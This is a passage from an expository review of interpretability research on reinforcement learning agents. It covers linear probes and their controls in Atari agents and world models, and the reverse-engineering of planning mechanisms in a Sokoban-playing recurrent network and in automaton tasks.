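The Pong agent had the highest possible score, but the game's variables were no easier to read from its network than from one with random weights. In 20 of the 22 games, the trained agent's network did worse than the untrained one. The clear exception was Tennis, where the agent was losing. Training for reward therefore seems to have made most of these variables harder to read, perhaps because the network kept only the information needed to choose an action.

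The Pong agent may still have had information about the ball. The probe had to predict the exact value of a byte, so a prediction one pixel off counted as wrong. To return the ball, an agent mainly needs to detect whether the ball is above or below its paddle, which AtariARI does not label. A probe could do badly on each height separately even if the network clearly encoded the difference between them.

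The choice of label has made a large difference elsewhere. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a network trained on Othello games. Linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time, which suggested that the network did not encode the board in a simple way. When researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about what a network encodes is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the variable and dataset. Anand and colleagues called their results on PPO agents preliminary and asked for tests on more policies.

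### The ball in IRIS and DIAMOND

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) used AtariARI's labels to probe two newer systems, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. Both are world models, networks that predict how the game will respond to actions, and agents built with them have scored well on Atari 100k. Zhang did not probe the separate policy network that chooses the actions, so the results concern only what the world models encode. The agents might use only part of that information.

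IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens, one for each square of a 4 × 4 grid, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the next tokens. DIAMOND uses a diffusion model, which produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Its network narrows to a bottleneck and then widens again.

Zhang took 10,000 frames from each game and trained two kinds of probe on every layer. One was ridge regression, a linear probe that chooses its weights w and offset b to minimise

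Σ (y − w·h − b)² + α‖w‖²

where y is the true value, h is the list of activations, and the last term discourages large weights. Zhang set α to 1 throughout. The other probe was a small neural network with two hidden layers. The measure was R² on frames that the probe had not seen:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A negative R² means that the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. These are the Breakout results, using the best layer of each model:

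| What the probe receives | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Model with random weights | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| IRIS, neural-network probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
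| DIAMOND, neural-network probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and score almost as well from the screen itself, so the near-perfect results for them are not evidence of learning. Only the ball results show that the models made something easier to read than it is on the screen. An R² of 0.85 still means that the typical error is about 39% as large as it would be from always guessing the average position. For the ball's height in Breakout, the error is about 65% as large. Both models did much better in Pong, where linear probes reached an R² of 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

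Probe results vary more between layers in DIAMOND than in IRIS. In DIAMOND, the linear probe fails to recover the ball's position in the early layers, does best at the bottleneck, and then gets worse. In one of the later layers its R² is −0.27, but a neural-network probe still reaches 0.91, so that layer encodes the position nonlinearly. In IRIS, the score rises only from 0.83 in the component that compresses single frames to 0.85 in the transformer that makes the predictions.

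Most of what the probe finds in IRIS therefore comes from compressing the picture, which doesn't require any knowledge of how the ball moves. Zhang suggests that the transformer may specialise in changes over time, which probes for the contents of a single frame would miss. Probing for the ball's speed and direction would be a better test of whether these models have learned the game's dynamics. Other researchers have probed agents for their future plans, which don't appear on the screen.

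### Pushing activations in the probe's direction

Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses the information that the probes found. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations, along which the probe's estimate of, say, the ball's position increases fastest. Zhang shifted the activations in the fifth layer by a distance α in that direction:

h′ = h + α·ŵ

where ŵ is the list of probe weights rescaled to length 1, and α now stands for the size of the shift. Zhang then used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's predicted probabilities for the next token had moved. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

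This conclusion needs a control that Zhang doesn't report, which is to shift the activations by the same distance in a random direction. A larger shift in almost any direction should change a network's output more. For small shifts, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, and evenly spaced numbers from zero upwards have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares. So a random direction that affects the output even slightly could produce the reported correlation.

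At α = 40, shifting along the paddle's direction produced a divergence of 0.033, compared with 0.002 for the ball's. This suggests the model is more sensitive to the paddle's direction, but without a random direction for comparison, we can't tell whether the ball's direction matters at all, since a shift of the same size in a random direction might also produce a divergence of 0.002.

The test also measures only how much the predictions changed, not whether they changed in the right way. If the direction controls the ball's position, shifting the activations along it toward "right" should make the model predict frames with the ball further to the right and everything else unchanged. That result would be much harder to explain as a side effect of disturbing the network.

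In another experiment, Zhang replaced the 16 tokens one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. Here the tokens act as controls for one another. The most important token in Breakout covered part of the score and the blocks, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. The ranking was similar whether the replacement was zero, an average or a random token, so it probably doesn't depend on how a token is replaced.

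### What to compare a probe with

A probe can succeed because the variable was easy to read from the input, because the architecture preserves it, or because the probe is powerful enough to compute it. Researchers need to rule out these explanations before attributing the result to the network's training.

Probing raw pixels tests whether the information was already easy to read from the input, as with the Breakout paddle. Probing an untrained network with the same architecture tests whether the architecture makes the information readable without any training. Shuffling the labels across frames checks the procedure itself, because a probe that still beats guessing must have access to information it shouldn't.

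A powerful probe, such as a large neural network, is a problem because it could find the ball even from raw pixels. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, or report results for both kinds, as Zhang did. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further check for language models, called a control task, in which each kind of input gets an arbitrary label that never changes. In Breakout, an experimenter could assign a random number to each ball position and train the probe to predict it. Unlike with shuffled labels, the probe can learn these numbers by memorising the one assigned to each position. A probe that predicts them nearly as well as the real coordinates is probably memorising the coordinates too.

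One of Zhang's controls, the model with random weights, looks doubtful. The probe for the paddle has an R² of −1.14 on this model, although it predicts the paddle almost perfectly from raw pixels. Anand and colleagues' untrained network, by contrast, preserved a good deal of information about Breakout. Even with useless input, a well-regularised probe should predict the average and score close to 0, so the large negative values suggest that the probes were overfitting.

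The same problem may affect the raw-pixel result for the ball. On a plain background, a linear probe could in principle find the ball's horizontal position by giving each pixel a weight equal to its horizontal coordinate. But the ball is tiny and can appear almost anywhere, so a probe with thousands of weights may not learn this from a few thousand frames. Zhang's results still show that the trained models make the ball much easier to find with this amount of data, though it is less certain how much of that is due to training.

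The strength of a probe's penalty on large weights can greatly change the score of an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) probed DINOv3, a vision model, for the positions of people and animals in computer-generated scenes. The trained model had an average R² of 0.88. A version with random weights had 0.33 with a fixed penalty, but 0.66 with one chosen by cross-validation.

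Their main argument is that a linear probe will succeed on almost any network that computes enough varied features of its input, including a random one. They show this in a small simulation whose input depends on just two hidden numbers. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly even when the weights were random. The trained network did no better, so the probe's accuracy could not distinguish it from the random one.

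They suggest also running the prediction in reverse, to find out how much of the variation in the network's activations the labels explain:

reverse R² = 1 − (variation left after predicting the activations from the labels) / (total variation in the activations)

In the simulation, reverse R² was about 0.2 for wide random networks and 0.99 for a trained network with a strong penalty on large weights. A trained network without that penalty was equally easy to probe but had a reverse R² of 0.78. DINOv3 scored 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the same model with random weights. So training had organised DINOv3's activations around the positions to some extent, but most of their variation reflected something else.

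A low reverse R² is not necessarily a fault, since a general-purpose model encodes many other things. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest was the easiest to probe and had the lowest reverse R². But the measure helps distinguish a variable that dominates a representation from one that a probe can merely extract.

Kutluozen and colleagues also trained probes on scenes drawn in one visual style and tested them on another. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the version with random weights. They did not study game-playing agents, but a researcher could easily run the same test in Atari by training a probe on ordinary Breakout frames and testing it on frames with a red ball and paddle, the change that ruined a PPO agent's score. If the probe's predictions of the ball's position stayed accurate, the agent's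 problem would more likely be in how it used the position than in how it encoded it.

### Do better representations go with better scores?

Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, measured this link directly. They trained encoders on 1.5 million recorded frames from each of nine Atari games, using several methods, not all of which used reward. They then froze each encoder and trained linear probes to predict whether a reward occurred on a given frame and which action a fully trained DQN agent would take. They also trained a version of Rainbow to play from the frozen encoder's output in 100,000 steps, with ten runs per game. Because the learning algorithm was the same each time, differences in score should come mainly from the encoders.

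The reward probe predicted the scores well, with a rank correlation of about 0.93 between its results and the interquartile mean score across the nine methods in their table. The action probe predicted them less well. Its published rank correlations were 0.57 for the median score and 0.39 for the interquartile mean, though the figures in the table give somewhat higher values, 0.63 and 0.53. Probing took about ten minutes, while each Rainbow run took 8 to 12 hours, so a reliable probe would save a lot of computing time.

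The strong correlation is partly expected, because an agent has to predict future reward to choose its actions, and an encoder that makes immediate reward easy to read helps with that prediction. Zhang and colleagues did not probe for objects, so the result does not show that encoders with clearer information about objects lead to better scores. Nine closely related methods are also a small sample. Two of them had almost equal results on the reward probe, 67.4 and 67.7 out of 100, but interquartile means of 0.50 and 0.83.

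A representation may also be useful beyond the current score. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, asked which kinds help an agent learn a new task. They trained DQN agents to reach a goal in a small maze, froze the layers that produce the representation, and trained the rest of the network to reach goals elsewhere. The experiment covered 150 representations and 173 new goals.

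They measured six properties of each representation. Diversity is high when the network represents two situations differently even though their expected reward is the same. An agent can do well on its original task without this distinction but may need it when the goal moves. Complexity reduction is high when the expected reward changes gradually as the activations change, which makes learning easier for the later layers. Sparsity is the share of units that are inactive on a typical input.

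No single property served as a general measure of a representation's quality. The best representations for transfer had high complexity reduction but were never at the extreme of any property. In networks with ordinary units, which output either zero or a positive number, many representations worked well for nearby goals but worse than starting from scratch for distant ones. Wang and colleagues found that transfer in these networks clearly worsened as diversity fell, but had no clear relationship with sparsity.

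Rainbow agents were first trained on the default versions of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout. Their representations were then frozen, and they had 10 million frames to learn the games' alternative modes. They generally learned faster than agents starting from scratch, while agents with a frozen random representation mostly failed to learn the new modes in that time. Earlier results showed that DQN agents often do poorly in new modes, so a policy can fail to transfer even when part of its network is reusable.

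With more time, a random encoder can be enough for expert play. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) describes agents whose three convolutional layers kept their random starting weights while the later layers learned as usual. All five Pong agents finished with scores between 16 and 20. In Breakout without sticky actions, three agents scored 221, 303 and 351, compared with 388 for an agent with a trained encoder. A high score in these games is therefore not evidence that the convolutional layers have learned anything about the game, although the later layers must have.

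The Pong agents with random encoders learned slowly, taking at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach an average score of zero as an agent with a trained encoder. Much of the delay came from the bright, mostly unchanging background, which left many units in the next layer permanently at zero. In a later experiment, none of the agents with a random encoder reached a training score of 18 within 50 million steps. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every frame, all of them reached that score within 5 million steps, and the number of working units rose from 3–6 to 59–63 out of 64.

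Norton found that the number of inactive units in a network was a poor guide to performance, although researchers often treat such units as a sign of a problem. One agent scored 18.8 at Pong with only three active units. In Breakout, a lower learning rate kept more units active, but scores fell, possibly because the agents learned more slowly. Most of these comparisons rest on one run per setting.

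Conversely, a system can fail even when its network encodes the right information. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reproduced LeWorldModel, a world model tested on a much simpler task than Atari, in which a dot has to reach a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. The model encodes each image and predicts how an action will change the encoding. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal.

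Singh trained one version of the model with mistakes in its image and action processing, and another with the mistakes corrected. Linear probes recovered the dot's position almost perfectly from both encoders, with R² values of 0.9977 and 0.9971, but did not detect that the flawed model could barely predict where the dot would go. The corrected model's prediction error on new data was 36 times lower.

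Planning success also varied widely. This table compares the corrected model with the one LeWorldModel's developers released and another of Singh's uncorrected models. Assuming that nothing moves would give a prediction error of 1. Near goals were 25 frames ahead in a recorded episode and far goals 100, and the planner had 50 steps to reach either.

| Model | Prediction error, one step ahead | Near goals reached | Far goals reached |
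|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's uncorrected model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% |
| Developers' released model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% |

Position was easy to read in every configuration that Singh trained, with an R² of about 0.99, and the developers had reported a similar result. Yet the models reached between 12% and 54% of far goals, and the one with the worst predictions reached the most. The two more accurate models tended to overshoot and finished further from the far goals, on average, than an agent moving at random. Each model was trained only once, and the uncorrected model also saw fewer past frames, so the experiment can't establish why it did better.

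LeWorldModel's developers had noticed a similar mismatch. Their model matched or beat a rival, PLDM, on the probes for this task but reached fewer goals. They attributed the shortfall to prediction or planning, not to the encoder.

Singh also found a failure that the probes could not have detected. He first tested planning in a simplified copy of the arena with a slightly different border and door, where his models reached fewer goals than random movement did. The probes still gave an R² of about 0.99 because he ran them on images from the original arena.

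## Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Most of the probes described so far looked for things already on the screen, such as the position of a ball. A plan concerns moves the agent has not made yet, so a probe can't simply read it from the screen. The most detailed search for plans inside a reinforcement learning agent uses the puzzle game Sokoban, and it revealed more about the network than the agent's score could.

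### Why Sokoban calls for planning

A Sokoban player walks around a small grid of walls and floor, pushing boxes onto target squares. The version in most of this research has four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 playing area. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but cannot pull one or push two at once. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, and unless that corner is a target, the level can no longer be solved.

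Other mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose one target is at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the first target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the second box and misses the 10 points for finishing the level.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on 900,000 randomly generated levels and tested them on new ones. They also made two harder sets. The medium set contains levels that a trained agent failed to solve in ten attempts, and the hard set contains levels that a stronger agent failed to solve in ten attempts.

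Their best agents used a network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has a memory laid out like the board, with a list of 32 numbers for every square in each of its three layers. The network updates this memory three times, in three "ticks", before each move:

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Here s is the memory, i is the encoded picture of the board, and f is one pass through the three layers. The memory carries over to the next move. Unlike MuZero, the DRC has no explicit world model and no program that tries out sequences of moves.

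After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A deep convolutional network without memory solved 96%, and I2A, an agent that does use a learned model to imagine future play, solved 84%. Guez and colleagues then made trained DRC agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board didn't change, but the network kept computing during these steps, and it then solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A simpler network whose memory was not laid out as a grid did not improve with the extra steps.

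Guez and colleagues took what they called a "behaviourist" approach to planning. They asked whether the agent coped with new levels, learned from limited data and made use of extra time, and did not define planning as any particular process inside the network. The DRC did well on all three, but each result has possible explanations other than planning. For example, its filters mostly pass information between neighbouring squares, so extra time might simply let information spread across the whole board before the network applies a learned rule of thumb.

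### Two concepts and a small probe

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a DRC to determine whether it plans. For their purposes, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide how it acts. This is close to the usual definition in reinforcement learning but doesn't require an explicit world model. The DRC they trained for 250 million steps solved 97.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

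They guessed that a network with a grid-shaped memory would also store its plans on the grid, so they chose two concepts that apply to individual squares. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept's value is one of the four directions or "never". If the agent is going to push a box right twice and then up, the second concept has the value "right" for the first two squares on the box's route and "up" for the third.

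The correct values depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode ended. A probe that gets them right at the start is predicting the agent's behaviour many moves ahead.

The smallest probes were linear classifiers that received only the 32 numbers for the square in question. Larger ones received the numbers for a 3 × 3 block of squares. Baseline probes received the contents of the same squares on the board. The table shows the average of Bush and colleagues' separate F1 scores for the five possible values.

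| What the probe receives | Agent's approach, 1 square | Agent's approach, 3 × 3 | Box push, 1 square | Box push, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board itself | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because a single square contains almost no information about the rest of the level. Comparing the columns is more informative. Adding the neighbouring squares as input doubles the baseline's score but improves the network probes' scores much less, so the network already stores most of its information about a square's future at that square.

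The same method also ruled out the possibility that the agent stores its plan as an ordered list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". The network seems to store where things will move, but not when. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes of the board, despite having 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes.

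### How the plans develop

The probe's predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows, which usually trace connected routes from boxes to targets. To find out how the routes form, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks per episode. The decoded arrows became more accurate over those ticks in all three layers.

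"Accurate" here means that the arrows matched what the agent later did. The score would also rise if the agent were slowly settling on a bad plan, so the rise alone doesn't show that the plans were improving. But the agent also solved more medium and hard levels after standing still, which suggests that many of the plans did improve.

Bush and colleagues watched the arrows appear tick by tick and saw some routes grow forward from boxes and others backward from targets until they met, often several at once. They compare this to bidirectional search, a standard technique in which a program searches from both the start and the goal.

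Some of the routes changed in ways that look like evaluation. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box and target, then switched to a longer route around it. In others, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, then one route switched to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through an episode, the arrows went around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows only sometimes changed.

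These are selected examples from levels that the researchers designed, so they can't show how often such corrections happen. A more systematic test used levels like the one with the blocked corridor, in which the agent has to pass up an easy point at the entrance. Without extra time, the agent solved at least half of the levels with corridors two squares long. To solve at least half, it needed two extra steps when the corridors were ten squares long and three when they were 14. We would expect this if a plan has to grow backward from the far end before it can affect the first push. Any process that passes information from square to square would also take longer in a longer corridor, but the decoded arrows grew back from the far end, and the agent's first move changed when they reached the entrance.

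### Rewriting the plan

The probes could still have been detecting a by-product of the agent's decisions. Bush and colleagues tested this by editing the network's memory, much as Zhang did with IRIS. They chose a square and a value, such as "right" or "never", and added the probe's weights for that value to the memory at that square.

They did this in two kinds of level, one where the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and one where it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They designed 25 levels of each kind and expanded each set to 200 by rotating and reflecting the levels. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

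For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar length. The table shows the average success rate for five trained probes and for five random ones.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained | Agent's path, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

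The random vectors provide a control that Zhang's test lacked. The success criterion is also stricter, because the agent had to change its behaviour in the way the researchers had predicted and still solve the level.

The random vectors worked more often than one might expect on the agent's path, and their success rate had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points in every layer. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short path can divert the agent from it. The result for boxes at layer 3 is therefore the most convincing in the table, at 80.6% against 4.1% for random vectors.

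Another experiment used 200 corridor levels that the agent always failed without extra time. Editing the network's memory to represent the agent stepping into the corridor, or the box at the entrance moving out of the way, let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Merely disrupting the network would be unlikely to do this. The edit seems to have supplied the part of the plan that the network had not had time to compute.

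Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes for each copy and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when it stood still for five steps before acting. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also tended to gain more from the extra time. This fits the idea that the network uses the time to improve its plans, but it is weaker evidence than the edits, since many abilities improve together early in training.

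### Harder levels and pacing

At about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC and tested it on hard levels from the standard set (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. They then tried to redirect the agent at about 24,000 points in these levels by editing only the square where the box or agent stood.

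Editing the plan for a box changed its direction as intended in 49% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would obviously have trapped the box, which the network tended to resist. Counting a case as a success if at least one of the safe alternatives worked raised the figure to 82.5%. The corresponding figures for the agent's own path were 7% and 21%, far below the success rates in the handmade levels. The two experiments edited different numbers of squares, which may explain part of the gap. The agent's path also probably follows mostly from the plan for the boxes, so it has an independent effect only when there are two clear ways to walk somewhere.

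The study also helps explain why standing still is useful. The agent could solve some levels only with six extra steps. Without those steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time allowed the plan to develop before the agent made an irreversible move.

The agent had also learned to give itself time to plan. It sometimes walked in a small loop without touching a box, usually within the first five steps of a level. Its decoded plans were worse than usual when a loop began and improved faster than usual during the loop. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early loops. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Each step slightly reduces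 the agent's reward, so someone looking only at scores would count the loops as a flaw.

They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, predicting each one's outcome and choosing the best. They found strong evidence of plans but no sign that the network stored a value for each one, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in this sense. Bush and colleagues had described the same kind of network as searching, based on how its plans grew and changed. To decide between these descriptions, researchers had to find out how the network builds a plan.

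### Path channels and plan extension kernels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's weights and found that they no longer needed probes. The DRC has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a certain direction, for example right in one channel and down in another. The researchers call these path channels, and they counted 59, including some for the agent's own movements and some that combine directions.

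To check their labels for the channels, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, while still letting them respond to the current board. The number of medium levels solved fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%, and erasing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41%. Some path channels store moves for roughly the next ten steps and others store later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

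The plans grow through the network's kernels, the small filters that compute a square's new value from the old values around it. In a simplified example, a row of seven squares has a box on the first and a target on the seventh. The box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 6. In the "box moves right" channel, the network starts by marking square 1, where the box is, and square 6, next to the target. On each pass, a forward kernel extends the route from square 1 by one square to the right, and a backward kernel extends the route from square 6 by one square to the left. Squares 2 and 5 are marked after one pass, and squares 3 and 4 after two, which completes the route. Growing the route from the box alone would have taken five passes.

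Negative contributions at the box and the target stop the route from extending past either one. Other kernels let a route turn by passing it from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels are weaker than the ones that extend a route straight ahead, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue ahead.

The same kernels also let the network abandon a route that hits a wall. Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and the kernels that extended the route carry these values back along it, weakening it square by square. In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing backward from the target reached a fork and continued straight up, because the straight kernels are stronger. It later turned and hit a wall. The negative value spread back to the fork and weakened the route there, and the other branch then grew until it met the route coming from the box.

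Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by making the negative values at the wall positive. The network's planned route then went straight through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at points where the value at a planned square had suddenly weakened next to a negative one. Changing the sign prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in the channels for later moves and 49% in the channels for imminent moves, where negative values also have other uses.

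One of those uses is choosing between routes. If two directions compete for the same square, the channels for imminent moves suppress each other until only the stronger stays active. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

This mechanism provides better evidence of evaluation than the selected examples did, because the network detects and discards impossible routes. But it mostly evaluates whether a route can be completed. The researchers argue that the strength of a path channel also works somewhat like an estimate of value, although it doesn't seem to include the penalty for each step. They gave the network two partial routes for a box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares, and it chose the longer one. In ordinary levels, the shorter route usually connects first, so the network appears to prefer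 short routes. Scores on those levels would not distinguish this rule from the one the reward was meant to teach, as with the coin at the end of each CoinRun level.

Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers fix a failure. The network was trained on small boards and could solve simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide, but in larger ones its plans faded before the two ends met. Multiplying the relevant kernels by 1.2 made the plans last longer and raised the limit to 25 squares. Larger increases could make the network's activity chaotic.

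### How far the findings extend

Probes find only the concepts that researchers look for. The later study inspected every channel and found information similar to what Bush and colleagues had found, so the plans are probably not an artefact of the probes. It also found that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the path channels for the agent's movements redirected it in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for edits based on the earlier probe. The studies are not fully independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR.AI is an author of all three.

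The reverse-engineering is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They can't yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its route. Four more DRCs trained from different random seeds developed similar channels and kernels, so the main structure is at least not peculiar to one run.

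Sokoban suits this architecture unusually well. The memory has a place for every square, a push affects only nearby squares, and the boxes and targets are obvious starting points for a search from both ends. An agent that sees through a moving camera would have none of these advantages. Bush and colleagues did find similar signs of planning in a ResNet, which has no memory and seems to refine its plan from layer to layer, and they report early probing results from a simplified Pac-Man. Other researchers have found evidence of look-ahead in a chess network. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a less orderly environment.

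## Hidden automata that separate reward from knowledge of the state

Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts a Sokoban network might store. In a small enough task, a researcher can know the environment's exact state at every step and calculate the best possible score. Allchin (2026) built a set of such tasks in *When Does Reward Teach State?* to test whether agents that earn reward have learned the underlying state.

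### Steering a parity counter

Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them according to the symbols it reads. A table gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol, and one or more of the states are "accepting". The parity automaton has two states, even and odd. It starts in even, which is also its accepting state. Reading a 1 switches it to the other state, and reading a 0 leaves it where it is, so the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

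Allchin turned these machines into games of partial control. On each step, the agent has a fixed probability, usually 0.5, of choosing the next symbol. Otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent sees all the symbols so far, whether it controls the current step, and how many steps remain, but never the automaton's state. It gets a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

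A five-step episode of parity might go like this:

| Step | Who chooses | Symbol | 1s so far | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Environment | 1 | 1 | Odd |
| 2 | Agent | 0 | 1 | Odd |
| 3 | Environment | 1 | 2 | Even |
| 4 | Environment | 1 | 3 | Odd |
| 5 | Agent | 1 | 4 | Even |

Before step 5 the state is odd, so the agent wins only by choosing 1. It is certain to win if it has kept count, and otherwise it can only guess. Its choice at step 2 didn't matter, because it could correct for either symbol at the end. If the environment had chosen the last symbol, the result would have been a coin toss whatever the agent knew.

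### The best possible score

The chance of winning with perfect play can be worked out backwards from the end of the episode. Let V(q, r) be that chance when the automaton is in state q with r steps left, and let c be the probability that the agent controls a step:

V(q, 0) = 1 if q is accepting, and 0 if not

V(q, r) = c · max V(q′, r − 1) + (1 − c) · average V(q′, r − 1)

Here q′ ranges over the states that the different symbols lead to. When the agent has control, it picks the best of these states. Otherwise, the environment picks one at random.

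In parity with c = 0.5, from either state, one symbol leads to even and the other to odd. With one step left, the value of either state is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With two steps left, both next states are worth 0.75, so the value is again 0.75, and the same holds for episodes of any length.

Allchin divides an agent's success rate by this optimum, so an agent that wins 60% of its parity episodes scores 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. Optimal play scores 1. Random play wins half of all parity episodes and so scores 0.67, whereas on the human-normalised scale for Atari it scores 0.

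### Testing for the state

A linear probe predicts the true state from the agent's activations as it plays. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy on new episodes minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If an agent spends half its time in each parity state, the gap can be at most 0.5.

To test whether the networks could represent the state at all, Allchin used supervised learning to train networks of the same kinds on random play, with the correct state as a label at every step. The main one was a GRU, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory. It learned the counting tasks perfectly and stayed accurate on sequences four times as long as those in training. So if the probe finds nothing in a GRU trained on reward, the reason is what the network learned rather than a limit on what it could represent.

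Together, the measurements distinguish two kinds of failure. In a perception gap, the network could represent the state, but the probe can't decode it from the trained agent. In a planning gap, the probe can decode the state, but the agent still gets much less reward than it could.

A product checksum illustrates a perception gap. Barcode numbers end in a check digit that makes a weighted sum of the digits a multiple of 10, and the automaton for this rule has 20 states and ten symbols. The agent scored 0.18 on this task, with a probe gap of 0.03. A task in which the sequence of symbols must end with 1000 illustrates a planning gap. The agent scored 0.41 on it, with a probe gap of 0.62. Allchin argues that someone who saw only the scores would find two failing agents and miss that they needed opposite remedies.

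The checksum score is more informative than this suggests. Random play satisfies the rule one time in ten, and the optimum is 0.55, so random play also scores 0.10/0.55, or 0.18. The agent had learned nothing useful, and a scale with random play at 0 would have shown this clearly without a probe.

In the other example, "ends with 1000", an agent can play optimally without knowing the state. Whenever it has control, it only has to watch the countdown and choose 1 when four steps remain and 0 on each of the last three. Each of those symbols comes out right with probability 0.75, so the best possible success rate is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. The state is easy to decode because it depends on the last few symbols, but the low score may reflect poor use of the countdown rather than a failure to use the state.

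A test on the related task "ends with 101" has the same problem. Shifting the agent's activations along the direction the probe found changed its actions no more than a random shift did (0.04 compared with 0.09, in one run). Allchin takes this as evidence that the agent had the state but did not use it, but an agent that played this task perfectly could also ignore the state.

### Comparisons across tasks and within them

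Allchin also compared scores and probe results across the 15 tasks in the original suite. The rank correlation between an agent's shortfall from optimal reward and its probe gap was −0.29, where −1 would mean that the probe always did worse when the agent fell further short, and 0 would mean no relationship. Nine agents fell at least 0.25 short of the optimum, and their probe gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.65.

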